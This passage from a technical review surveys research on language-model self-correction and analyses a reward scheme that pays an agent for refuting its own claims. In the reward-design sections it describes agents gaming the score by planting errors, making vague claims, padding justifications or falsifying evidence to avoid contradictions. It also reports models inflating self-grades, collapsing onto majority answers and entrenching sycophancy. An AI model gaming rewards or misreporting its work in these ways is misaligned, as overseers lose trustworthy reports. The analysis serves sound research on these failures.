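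The leniency was mostly useful here. The models had been flagging between 19% and 69% of correct solutions as wrong, and one of the researchers read 50 of these false alarms and found 41 plainly wrong. For one model, the false-alarm rate fell by 3.5 points, while the share of wrong solutions it caught fell by 1.6 points. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, that is an improvement whenever more than about 31% of the solutions are correct (1.6 ÷ 5.1). But when the researchers let two of the models reason before judging, the false-alarm rate was only about 6% to begin with, and the leniency had no measurable benefit.

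An agent that reviews its record in one long conversation could therefore judge the fortieth claim by a different standard from the first. Starting a new conversation for each claim would prevent this but would also remove the leniency that reduced false alarms, so developers need to measure both rates in the setup they intend to use.

More supporting detail can move the threshold the other way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that checked work accompanied by a record of how it was done. The paper reports that longer records did not impair error detection but made susceptible models reject more correct work, by 21 points on average when nobody was named as the source. Each entry in a claim record needs enough support to be testable, but attaching the full log of how the agent reached a claim could lead a checker to reject more true claims.

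## What experiments on self-correction have found

In 2023, reports of large gains from two methods raised hopes that language models could improve their answers by criticising them. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and others, a model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it. In Reflexion, by Shinn and others, described earlier, an agent reads its own diagnoses of failed attempts. Huang and colleagues then examined the sources of such gains and found that little of the improvement came from self-correction.

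The experiments used GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (1,221 five-option questions) and HotpotQA (the 100 questions on which Reflexion had done well, each requiring the model to combine several facts). A model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the experimenters checked each answer against the answer key and stopped as soon as one was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

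| Model and test | First answer | With the answer key | One round without it | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

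The answer key helps even a model that learns nothing from reviewing its answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Guessing among the options it hadn't yet tried would have corrected half of its wrong answers within two rounds and raised its accuracy to 87.9%, so most of the gain could have come from the key.

Huang and colleagues also found that a poor first prompt can make revision look more effective than it is. One Self-Refine task was to write a text that used every concept on a list. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When they wrote a clearer first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered it to 75.1.

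Their third objection is that comparisons with a single answer ignore the extra computation. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another for two rounds scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But the debate used nine responses, and a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. A second pass should therefore have to beat a majority vote that uses the same number of responses.

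### The case for fairer prompts

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that the test conditions had held the models back. Huang and colleagues had run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 1, which makes the models' choice of words partly random. Some of the prompts also implied that the first answer was wrong. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a snake in tall grass is in a field. It switched to "tropical forest" when told to find problems with this answer and then improve it, but kept "field" when asked instead whether that was the most appropriate answer.

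With fair prompts and a temperature of zero, revision raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 75.92% to 76.00%, or to 76.49% when the model gave its reasons before its verdict. On 1,221 questions, the number Huang and colleagues used, those gains amount to one question and seven questions. When the first prompt didn't ask for reasoning, a second pass with reasons raised accuracy from 75.35% to 75.92%, the same score the model got on its first attempt when it reasoned from the start.

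Huang and colleagues had also tested GPT-4-Turbo at a temperature of zero, with three review prompts. After one round of review, its accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 91.5% to between 88.0% and 91.0%, depending on the prompt. The prompt that only asked the model to verify its answer and explain caused the smallest loss, a single problem. The two studies suggest that neutral wording prevents much of the loss in accuracy but adds very little accuracy.

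In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi and others (2024) reviewed the conflicting results. According to Stav and colleagues, the survey argues that impractical setups and unfair evaluations had made self-correction look better than it was. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) note in *The Calibration Floor* that the survey also identifies reliable error detection as a recurring condition for success.

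### Which tasks benefit from a second pass

Stav and colleagues had five newer models revise their answers on several kinds of task, with no outside information and a temperature of zero. In the SAT problems, a model must find true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. BBEH contains difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert-level questions. The table shows accuracy before and after revision.

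| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0% | 17.0 → 25.7% | 27.8 → 26.5% | 9.5 → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6% | 28.8 → 31.9% | 35.0 → 34.5% | 11.0 → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7% | 35.3 → 47.0% | 39.0 → 42.8% | 13.5 → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9% | 38.2 → 43.4% | 42.0 → 47.8% | 16.5 → 23.5% |
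| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100% | 80.9 → 82.3% | 84.0 → 85.1% | 34.2 → 35.4% |

These results are much better than those from 2023. The gains are largest on SAT, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Revision turned right answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1% of SAT problems.

On the other tasks, many answers changed between right and wrong with little effect on overall accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of the multiple-choice BBEH questions but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. On HLE, it answered 11.0% of questions correctly at first and 13.5% after revision, but only 2.5% both times. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, about 1.5% of questions would be right both times, so the model's second answer was close to a fresh guess.

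Stav and colleagues had two other models rate each BBEH subtask for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning they require. The average gain from revision was larger on subtasks with higher ratings, with correlations of 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning. Film recommendation, which rated low on both, showed little or no gain. The worst result came from the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

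Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote among several first answers, so some of these gains may come from the extra computation.

### The same procedure across 29 models

Zhang's study, the source of the earlier BoolQ example, tested 29 models with publicly available weights on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. Not every model was run on every test, so the study covers 82 combinations of model and test.

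| Test | Combinations where revision lowered accuracy | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 20 of 28 | Olmo-3.1-32B, 85.8 → 87.6% | Devstral-2-123B, 91.4 → 30.5% |
| GSM8K | 10 of 28 | Llama-3.1-8B, 17.4 → 43.0% | Gemma-3-12B, 17.8 → 5.8% |
| Corr2Cause | 9 of 26 | Qwen3-Coder-30B, 56.1 → 83.7% | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 81.7 → 40.4% |

Most models start above 80% on BoolQ, which makes a net gain harder. Even when a model improves a lot overall, it can change many correct answers to wrong ones. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 answers but got 44 wrong that it had right at first, which was 19.1% of its initially correct answers.

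Zhang then gave 11 of the models five different review instructions for the same first answers to BoolQ. Two encouraged the model to keep its answer, two encouraged it to switch, and one was neutral. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. A refutation bonus would act a little like an instruction to switch, since it rewards an agent for finding fault.

An agent might avoid the damage by choosing which answers to revise. Zhang trained small programs to make this choice from the first answer alone, using features such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the expected format. Selective revision helped Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, where accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% with every answer revised and 86.0% with selective revision. It did not help Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, where accuracy stayed at 56.1%, although revising every answer would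 have raised it to 83.7%.

Compared with keeping every first answer, selection produced small median gains of 0.5 points on BoolQ, 0.1 on GSM8K and 0.3 on Corr2Cause. Zhang describes these results as exploratory because the surviving records do not confirm that every run used separate questions for tuning and testing.

Some of Zhang's first scores are suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-72B scored 40.9% on GSM8K before revision, but Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, measured 95.1% for the same model and test. One of Zhang's runs limited each answer to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which may be too short for some solutions. In another, about half of the first reasoning traces reached their length limit before the model finished. A second pass may therefore help mainly by giving the model another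 chance to state its answer. Devstral's 30.5% after revision also looks like a fault in the output, since random answers to yes-or-no questions would score about 50%.

### When repaired formatting looks like repaired reasoning

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of the apparent self-correction comes from such faults. A marking program typically searches a model's output for an answer in an agreed form and marks the response wrong if it finds none. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly but runs out of space before stating the answer. If it states the answer on the second pass, its score rises even though its reasoning hasn't improved.

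They split each change in accuracy into three parts:

change in accuracy = net change where both answers were readable + gain from answers that became readable − loss from answers that became unreadable

Only the first part can safely count as a change in the answer itself. Chen and colleagues calculated the three parts for 29 combinations of model, test and prompt, using Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Gemma-4-12B. In the table below, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions and TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions. The changes are in percentage points, and small discrepancies come from rounding.

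| Model and test | Total change | Both answers readable | Became readable | Became unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0 | +10.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0 | +4.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0 |

The same fault can also make revision look harmful. In the first version of the experiment, the prompts showed the answer format with a placeholder, which the models sometimes copied instead of filling in. The review prompt also encouraged long solutions that ran out of space. Under those prompts, revision appeared to lower Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on GSM8K by 6.8 points, but formatting accounted for almost all of that loss. With better prompts and more space, revision appeared to raise accuracy by 1.0 point, all of it due to formatting.

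A model that turns an unreadable answer into a readable one may also have rethought the problem. To test this, Chen and colleagues forced each model to add a final answer in the permitted form, such as a single letter, to the text it had already written. In the eight cases with the most unreadable first answers, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent gain and the gain among readable answers. Qwen3.5-9B's gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. Some of the remaining gain may be real correction, or forcing an answer may have given the model another attempt.

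When Qwen3.5-4B left a GSM8K answer unreadable, the researchers added "Therefore, my final answer is" to its solution and let it continue. The model then gave the right answer in 63.5% of these cases, compared with 19.2% under the full revision procedure.

Most of the TriviaQA gain was not due to formatting, and the two smallest models often changed readable answers, with a net loss on five of their six tests. But formatting also affected the results when Chen and colleagues tried a published prompt that instructs a model to keep its answer if it is confident and update it otherwise. The original study reported that this prompt and a follow-up question raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 74.9% to 78.5%. The same procedure lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 89.5% to 88.2%, partly because the prompt requires the answer to be placed between pairs of hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings.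 This doesn't refute the original result, since nobody can now run the version of GPT-3.5 that produced it.

An agent rewarded for refuting itself could exploit the same confusion. If its scorer treated an unreadable entry as a false claim, the agent could rewrite the entry clearly and earn a refutation bonus without correcting anything. The scorer should determine what the first entry claimed before deciding whether the second refutes it.

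### Whether stronger models correct fewer of their errors

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) argues that better models are worse at correcting the mistakes they make. He gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, collected their wrong answers and asked each model to check and correct its own. In a separate test, he asked the models whether each wrong solution was correct.

| Model | First accuracy | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Corrected | 95% interval |
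|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 45 (26.8%) | 20–34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 43 (29.1%) | 22–37% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 5 (16.7%) | 6–35% |

Li calls this the "accuracy-correction paradox". He proposes that a stronger model's remaining errors are deeper, such as misunderstanding the problem, while a weaker model makes more arithmetic slips that it can fix by checking. This is plausible, and it resembles the earlier example in which revision quickly fixes guesses but leaves stable misconceptions in place.

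The evidence for this is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and the 95% interval for its correction rate includes the rates of both other models. Four more successful corrections would have given it the highest rate of the three. The evidence that DeepSeek's errors were deeper is also uncertain, because the models classified their own errors and may have misclassified them.

In Stav and colleagues' data, the strongest model, Gemini Pro, had the lowest recovery rate of the five on open-answer BBEH questions, at about 9%. On multiple-choice BBEH questions its recovery rate was 25%, the second highest, and on SAT it corrected every error. The kind of task seems to affect recovery at least as much as the strength of the model does.

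Li's results show that a model's ability to recognise errors can differ from its ability to correct them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong answers but corrected 29%, presumably because it sometimes solved the problem again without identifying what had gone wrong. When Li also had the models suggest where each error was, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku made fewer corrections, perhaps because the suggested locations were often wrong. Li concludes that such hints hurt all three models, but in his own figures DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight.

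Li asked the models to revise only their wrong answers, so the study doesn't measure how often they would have changed right answers to wrong ones. This matters most for DeepSeek, the strongest model, whose five corrections would have been cancelled if it had spoiled five of its 470 right answers, or about 1%. GPT-3.5 would have had to spoil 45 of its 332 right answers, nearly 14%, to lose its gains. A strong model can therefore gain little from a second pass even if Li is wrong about the depth of its errors.

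### Reasoning models that check as they go

A reasoning model can notice and fix a mistake in its chain of thought before giving an answer. This differs from a separate second pass because the model has not yet committed to an answer and no new message suggests that something might be wrong. Developers have also usually trained such models with rewards for correct answers, so the habit of checking comes partly from outside information. By the time anyone asks for a second pass, the model may already have corrected the errors it can catch.

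Silver and colleagues tested correction within a single answer. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and another model inserted an error, for example by changing an operation or moving a decimal point. The first model then continued as if it had written the altered text. In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times her normal pay for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B identified the contradiction and went back to 1.2. The researchers also had each model continue altered openings that a different model had written. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

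| Model | No inserted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ are reasoning models and the others are not. The Llama and Qwen results show that non-reasoning models can correct themselves without being asked, though they failed to do so more than half the time. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones. Many of the inserted errors contradicted the problem, which the model could still see.

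QwQ's drop to 24.0% suggests that its checking depends on the style of the preceding text. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* supports this with a similar experiment where changes of style, as well as errors, could impair recovery. An agent that continues from notes in an unfamiliar style might therefore check them less well.

Reasoning models correct themselves much less after reaching an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, analysed the chains of thought of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 chains from each model. They used another model to find each candidate answer in a chain, then compared it with the next.

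More than 90% of these further checks left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. Usually, less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first possible answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total but raised final accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones. The low rate of corrections doesn't conflict with DeepSeek-R1's recovery in Silver's experiment, because Kang and colleagues did not count mistakes that a model corrected before reaching its first answer.

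*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found the same problem in DeepSeek-R1. When the model checked its work after answering, it corrected only five failed answers, and all five corrections concerned formatting. In most cases it largely repeated its earlier reasoning.

Earlier in the chain, the benefit depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on answers that contained at least one detected failure. On some tasks suited to step-by-step work, the reasoning models reached the right answer two to three times as often. On LogiQA2, a logical reading test, the ordinary models recovered more often. The reasoning models did better on two image-based tests, mainly because they made fewer logical errors in the first place.

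### What is known about frontier models

Few of these second-pass experiments include a model close to the 2026 frontier. Zhang's study leaves out commercial frontier models. Stav and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved on SAT, BBEH and Codenames, but they used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE and the other word games. Tsui measured a blind spot of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025. This is smaller than the average for the open models but still large.

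Chen and colleagues tested two very large models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Revision appeared to raise their accuracy by 8 to 27.5 points, but on every test the net gain was zero among answers that were readable both before and after revision. These answers made up only 51% to 74% of the total, and the researchers treat the result as exploratory. It suggests that measurements of self-correction in large models can mislead, but it is weaker evidence of how well those models can correct themselves.

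The most encouraging results on hard problems come from mathematical proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that a system by Huang and Yang (2025), which repeatedly checks and refines proofs, reached the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad with publicly available models. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) found that proofs by a model trained to verify its own work improved over up to eight attempts, though the model's own verifier graded them. Proofs suit self-correction because a proof can contain everything needed to check it.

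Even so, repeated refinement can go wrong. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), the scores of competition proofs rose and fell from round to round. The full system included a stage that tried to prove intermediate conjectures separately. When the researchers removed this stage, six runs that had earned full marks with it ended at zero.

An agent could try to limit such damage by revising only the answers it judges to be wrong. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested a loop that does this. The models judged their own answers with 70% to 87% accuracy, and the loop corrected more answers than it spoiled. But over successive rounds the models became worse at recognising the right answers still in the loop, as one would expect if the easily recognised ones leave first.

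*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) examines how frontier models explain their errors rather than whether they can correct them. Lee asked six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to match three short texts to their writers' ages and genders. After many of the sessions, Lee revealed the right answers and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations. Yet when matching the texts without any hint about their source, it had the lowest accuracy of the six models (23%) and the highest average confidence (88%). The accuracy figures may not generalise beyond the three texts, but the result is a reason not to give a refutation bonus for a convincing account of what went wrong.

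## Setting the reward, and what happens when the model is its own judge

A refutation bonus has to be large enough that an agent gains by reporting its errors, but small enough that the agent can't gain by making errors on purpose. A simple model illustrates when a bonus can meet both conditions. Its numbers are invented because nobody seems to have trained an agent on such a bonus.

### How large the bonus can be

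Suppose the agent's score follows four rules:

- A claim that stands earns a.
- A false claim that comes to light costs c.
- If the agent refutes the claim itself, it earns back b.
- If the agent keeps quiet about a false claim, others find it with probability q.

The last column of the table uses a = 1, c = 2, b = 1.8 and q = 0.5.

| What the agent does | Average score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a true claim | a | 1 |
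| Makes no claim | 0 | 0 |
| Makes a false claim and refutes it | b − c | −0.2 |
| Makes a false claim and keeps quiet | (1 − q)a − qc | −0.5 |

A planted error scores b − c, so planting doesn't pay as long as b is at most c. Once the agent has discovered that one of its claims is false, owning up beats silence if b − c is greater than (1 − q)a − qc. This simplifies to:

b > (1 − q)(a + c)

Both conditions can hold only if (1 − q)(a + c) is less than c, which means q must exceed a ÷ (a + c). With a = 1 and c = 2, others must find more than a third of the errors that the agent hides. If they find half, any bonus above 1.5 and up to 2 works. If they find a quarter, no bonus works, because the agent needs more than 2.25 to admit its errors, but any bonus above 2 lets it gain by planting them.

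The minimum value of q is also the point at which an unreported falsehood starts to lose points on average. A bonus can therefore get an agent to report its errors, without rewarding it for planting them, only if outsiders already find enough errors that leaving one unreported loses points on average.

The bonus also encourages guessing, because an agent that expects to catch all its own mistakes loses only c − b on each wrong claim. Making a claim has a positive expected reward whenever the agent's confidence is above (c − b) ÷ (a + c − b). At b = 2, this is true of every guess, however unlikely it is to be correct. The best bonus is therefore the smallest one that makes admitting a mistake more rewarding than staying silent about it. That minimum shrinks as outside detection improves.

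| Share of hidden errors that others find (q) | Bonuses that work | Confidence needed for a claim to pay, with the smallest such bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | – |
| 50% | Above 1.5, up to 2 | 33% |
| 75% | Above 0.75, up to 2 | 56% |
| 90% | Above 0.3, up to 2 | 63% |

If outsiders found every error and there were no bonus, a claim would pay only at a confidence above 67%.

### What the model assumes

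The model assumes a risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about its average score. This is a reasonable starting point because ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score. An agent that preferred a small certain loss to a gamble would admit an error for a smaller bonus.

The model also assumes that outsiders never condemn a true claim, but occasional false alarms matter little here. When b and c are both 2, the agent would gain by disowning a true claim in advance only if outsiders condemned more than a third of true claims.

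A bigger problem is that the model uses one value of q for every error. Suppose others would find 90% of the agent's obvious errors and 10% of its obscure ones, and it makes equal numbers of both. On average they find half, so a bonus of 1.8 looks adequate. But the agent needs a bonus of only 0.3 to report an obvious error and 2.7 to report an obscure one. It will report the errors that others would probably have caught and hide the rest. It could also invent obscure falsehoods, each worth 0.7 points on average.

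The timing of the rewards can also change the result. If the agent earns the reward a as soon as it records a claim, and keeps it after a refutation, a planted error scores a + b − c. No bonus then works unless q exceeds a ÷ c, which raises the threshold for q in the example from one third to one half.

If planting errors increases the agent's reward, an agent that can make unlimited claims can collect unlimited reward. A cap on claims reduces the incentive to plant errors, because each planted error takes the place of a true claim worth a. Planting then increases the reward only if b exceeds a + c, so a bonus between 2.25 and 3 would work even when others find only a quarter of hidden errors. This holds only while the agent has enough true claims to reach the cap.

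Finally, the model leaves out the effort of searching. In the first table, admitting a fault scores 0.3 more than staying silent. If 5% of the agent's claims are false and a search always finds the fault, searching one claim gains 0.015 points on average. The agent will not search if the effort of each search outweighs that gain.

### Other ways to raise the score

An agent can also raise its score without planting anything, by making vague claims. "The upgrade helped the cluster" earns a, and almost nobody can show that it is false. A scorer could refuse to reward claims that come without a test, but a test can be vague too. In *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, fellows in an Anthropic safety programme tried to measure vagueness automatically. They checked how much a model's response helped another model predict relevant information from outside sources, such as web search results.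 The measure failed, as different predictor models gave conflicting results and the scores did not correlate with a ranking of models by users' votes.

Raising the penalty c discourages hidden errors but also gives the agent more reason to stay silent. Suppose c is 9, others find 90% of errors, and the agent can't find any of its own errors. A claim it holds with 80% confidence then loses 0.8 points on average, so the agent does better to leave it out, even though the claim could be useful to whoever runs the cluster.

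A flat bonus also steers the agent towards trivial claims. The agent could recheck forty server uptime figures in the time it takes to test whether last night's backup can be restored. If both kinds of claim are equally likely to be wrong, checking the uptime figures would earn forty times as many bonuses on average. The scorer could use the record's lists of justifications to give more weight to claims that support many others, but the agent writes those lists and could pad them.

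Penalising contradictions creates a different problem, because it can teach an agent to falsify new evidence to fit its old mistakes. Suppose the record contains the claim that every server in the payments cluster runs version 4, and ten other claims depend on it. The agent logs in to server K in that cluster and sees version 3. If it records this truthfully and changes nothing else, it is penalised for a contradiction. If it withdraws the general claim and the ten that depend on it, it avoids the penalty but loses eleven points, one for each claim. If it falsely records that K runs version 4, it loses nothing.

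### When self-grades set the reward

So far, somebody other than the agent has decided which claims are false. An agent that judges its own claims can overlook any error or declare any claim refuted. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when a model's judgement of its own work sets its reward. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement that produces a reward instead of doing the task.

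They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three setups:

- An outside score set the reward, and the model gave itself no grade.
- The model graded its own answer, but an outside score still set the reward.
- The model graded its own answer, and that grade was the reward.

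When Llama's grade of its own work set its reward, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With outside scoring and no self-grade, its accuracy was about 0.20. On average, self-grades that set the reward exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews.

When self-grades had no effect on the reward, they were close to the true accuracy or below it on reviews and arithmetic. On summaries they were still about 0.55 too high, so removing the incentive eliminated less than half of the inflation. Part of the remaining inflation may come from ROUGE, the outside score for summaries, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference version and so gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words.

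Africa and Ting also prove that inflation is the best strategy under these conditions. If honest work can earn at most r in a round, and the model can always award itself 1, it gives up at least 1 − r in reward each round it grades honestly. The proof doesn't show that training will produce this strategy, or that a model that inflates its grades will stop doing the task. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75% of the answers right.

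Both models are small, and giving oneself a high grade is easy to learn. A commenter on a forum post with the same title asked whether grades would also inflate if two models graded each other. The post's author expected them to, because each model's reward would then depend on the other. Nobody in the discussion had tested this, but the same could happen if two copies of an agent approved each other's refutations.

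### Rewarding the majority answer

A model can also act as its own judge without writing a grade. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a model for agreeing with itself:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a mathematics problem.
2. A program finds the most common final answer.
3. Every solution with that answer earns 1, and the others earn 0.
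4. The training algorithm updates the model, and the process repeats with new problems.

After training in this way on three collections of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored up to about twice as high as before on competition problems that it had not trained on. For two of the collections, it did about as well as the same model trained on them with the correct answers.

On the third and hardest collection, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. This maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with the majority. The collapse also happened on one of the easier collections when training went on longer.

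The early gains don't require the model to learn anything new. Suppose the model's most common answer is right on 70 of 100 questions, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one 20% of the time. Its accuracy is 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70%, but it never gets the other 30 questions right. A majority vote among the untrained model's answers would also score about 70%.

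He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how this sharpening works. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, and here the model's own answers take the place of the verified ones.) If training ran to its optimum with the majority answer held fixed, that answer's share of the model's responses would become:

new share = m × old share ÷ (m × old share + 1 − old share)

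The multiplier m is greater than 1, and it is larger when the training rule lets the model move further from its starting point. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is true. Suppose m is 2 and the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35%. Over four updates, the wrong answer's share rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91%, while the right answer's share falls to 5%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction.

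Encouraging the model to explore can slow this down. But according to a proof in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), exploration that treats all answers alike leaves their ranking unchanged. Such exploration can keep the model giving the right answer some of the time without ever making it the majority answer.

He et al. also tested majority voting and four rewards based on the model's confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five. Even with the most stable settings they could find, it collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. A reward for the probability of the whole text made the model collapse into very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewards for low uncertainty per word made it collapse into repetition.

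In another experiment, they trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model surer of the answer it already preferred. But when they trained the model on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, it began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. So the training can help on problems where the model is close to the right answer, even while it strengthens errors on others.

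*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an even earlier peak for three of the confidence rewards. Most models improved for about 20 training steps and then declined, some to below their starting accuracy. The early improvement came mainly from following instructions better, and models already trained to follow instructions gained little. Training also made the models use words such as "but" and "wait" less often. In Tsui's study of blind spots, words like these introduce corrections, so rewarding confidence may directly weaken the habit of self-correction that self-falsification needs.

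A collapse can be hard to notice. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes models trained by majority vote that put the same wrong answer in the answer box while most of their reasoning stayed orderly. They performed about as well on programming and general knowledge after the collapse as before, so tests on other subjects would not have revealed it. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when performance peaks. Developers can find that point with an outside check, a small set of problems that have known answers. Newer methods are designed to intervene before a wrong majority takes over, but as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

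### Stable faults get stronger

Training on agreement should strengthen the faults that a model repeats reliably and weaken those that vary. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 models, each deliberately given one of four faults. They trained the models with seven methods that encourage consistency. One method had the model review and improve its own draft, and another kept only answers that stayed the same across different formats.

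The training reduced reward hacking in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. Reward hacking includes writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly in general. The training reduced sycophancy in only 25% of runs and usually made it worse. The sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, almost always with the same pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. The fourth fault, reliance on misleading cues in restaurant reviews, showed no clear trend.

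As a control, Africa and Mani trained each model on one of its own answers to each question, without comparing or revising answers. This reduced the first two faults at similar rates but left sycophancy almost unchanged, so choosing or refining answers seems to have made sycophancy worse. Selecting answers with a separate reward model produced the same overall pattern, so the model doesn't have to be its own judge for this to happen.

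These faults were artificial, and the increase in sycophancy almost disappeared in models already trained to follow instructions. Still, an agent's stable misconceptions resemble the sycophantic models' habit, because the agent repeats them whenever it checks its answers. Training the agent to be consistent could remove its varying guesses and make its misconceptions more frequent.

### Labels that predict one another

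A different way of rewarding consistency gives much better results. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. It labels a large set of claims as true or false without any correct answers, and then trains a model on the labels. It looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

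Mutual predictability, weighted by α, measures how well a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. If the labels follow one concept that the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness, each label is easy to predict. Labels contradict each other if, for example, they mark two different answers to the same sum as true.

The search usually starts with eight random labels. At each step, the model labels another claim or relabels an old one, and the program repairs any contradictions this causes. The program keeps the change if the score goes up. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, so that the search doesn't get stuck with an early mistake.

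The table compares models trained on ICM's labels with models trained on external labels. The last column gives results for an older method, contrast-consistent search, which looks inside a model for a signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation.

| Task | ICM labels | Outside labels | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
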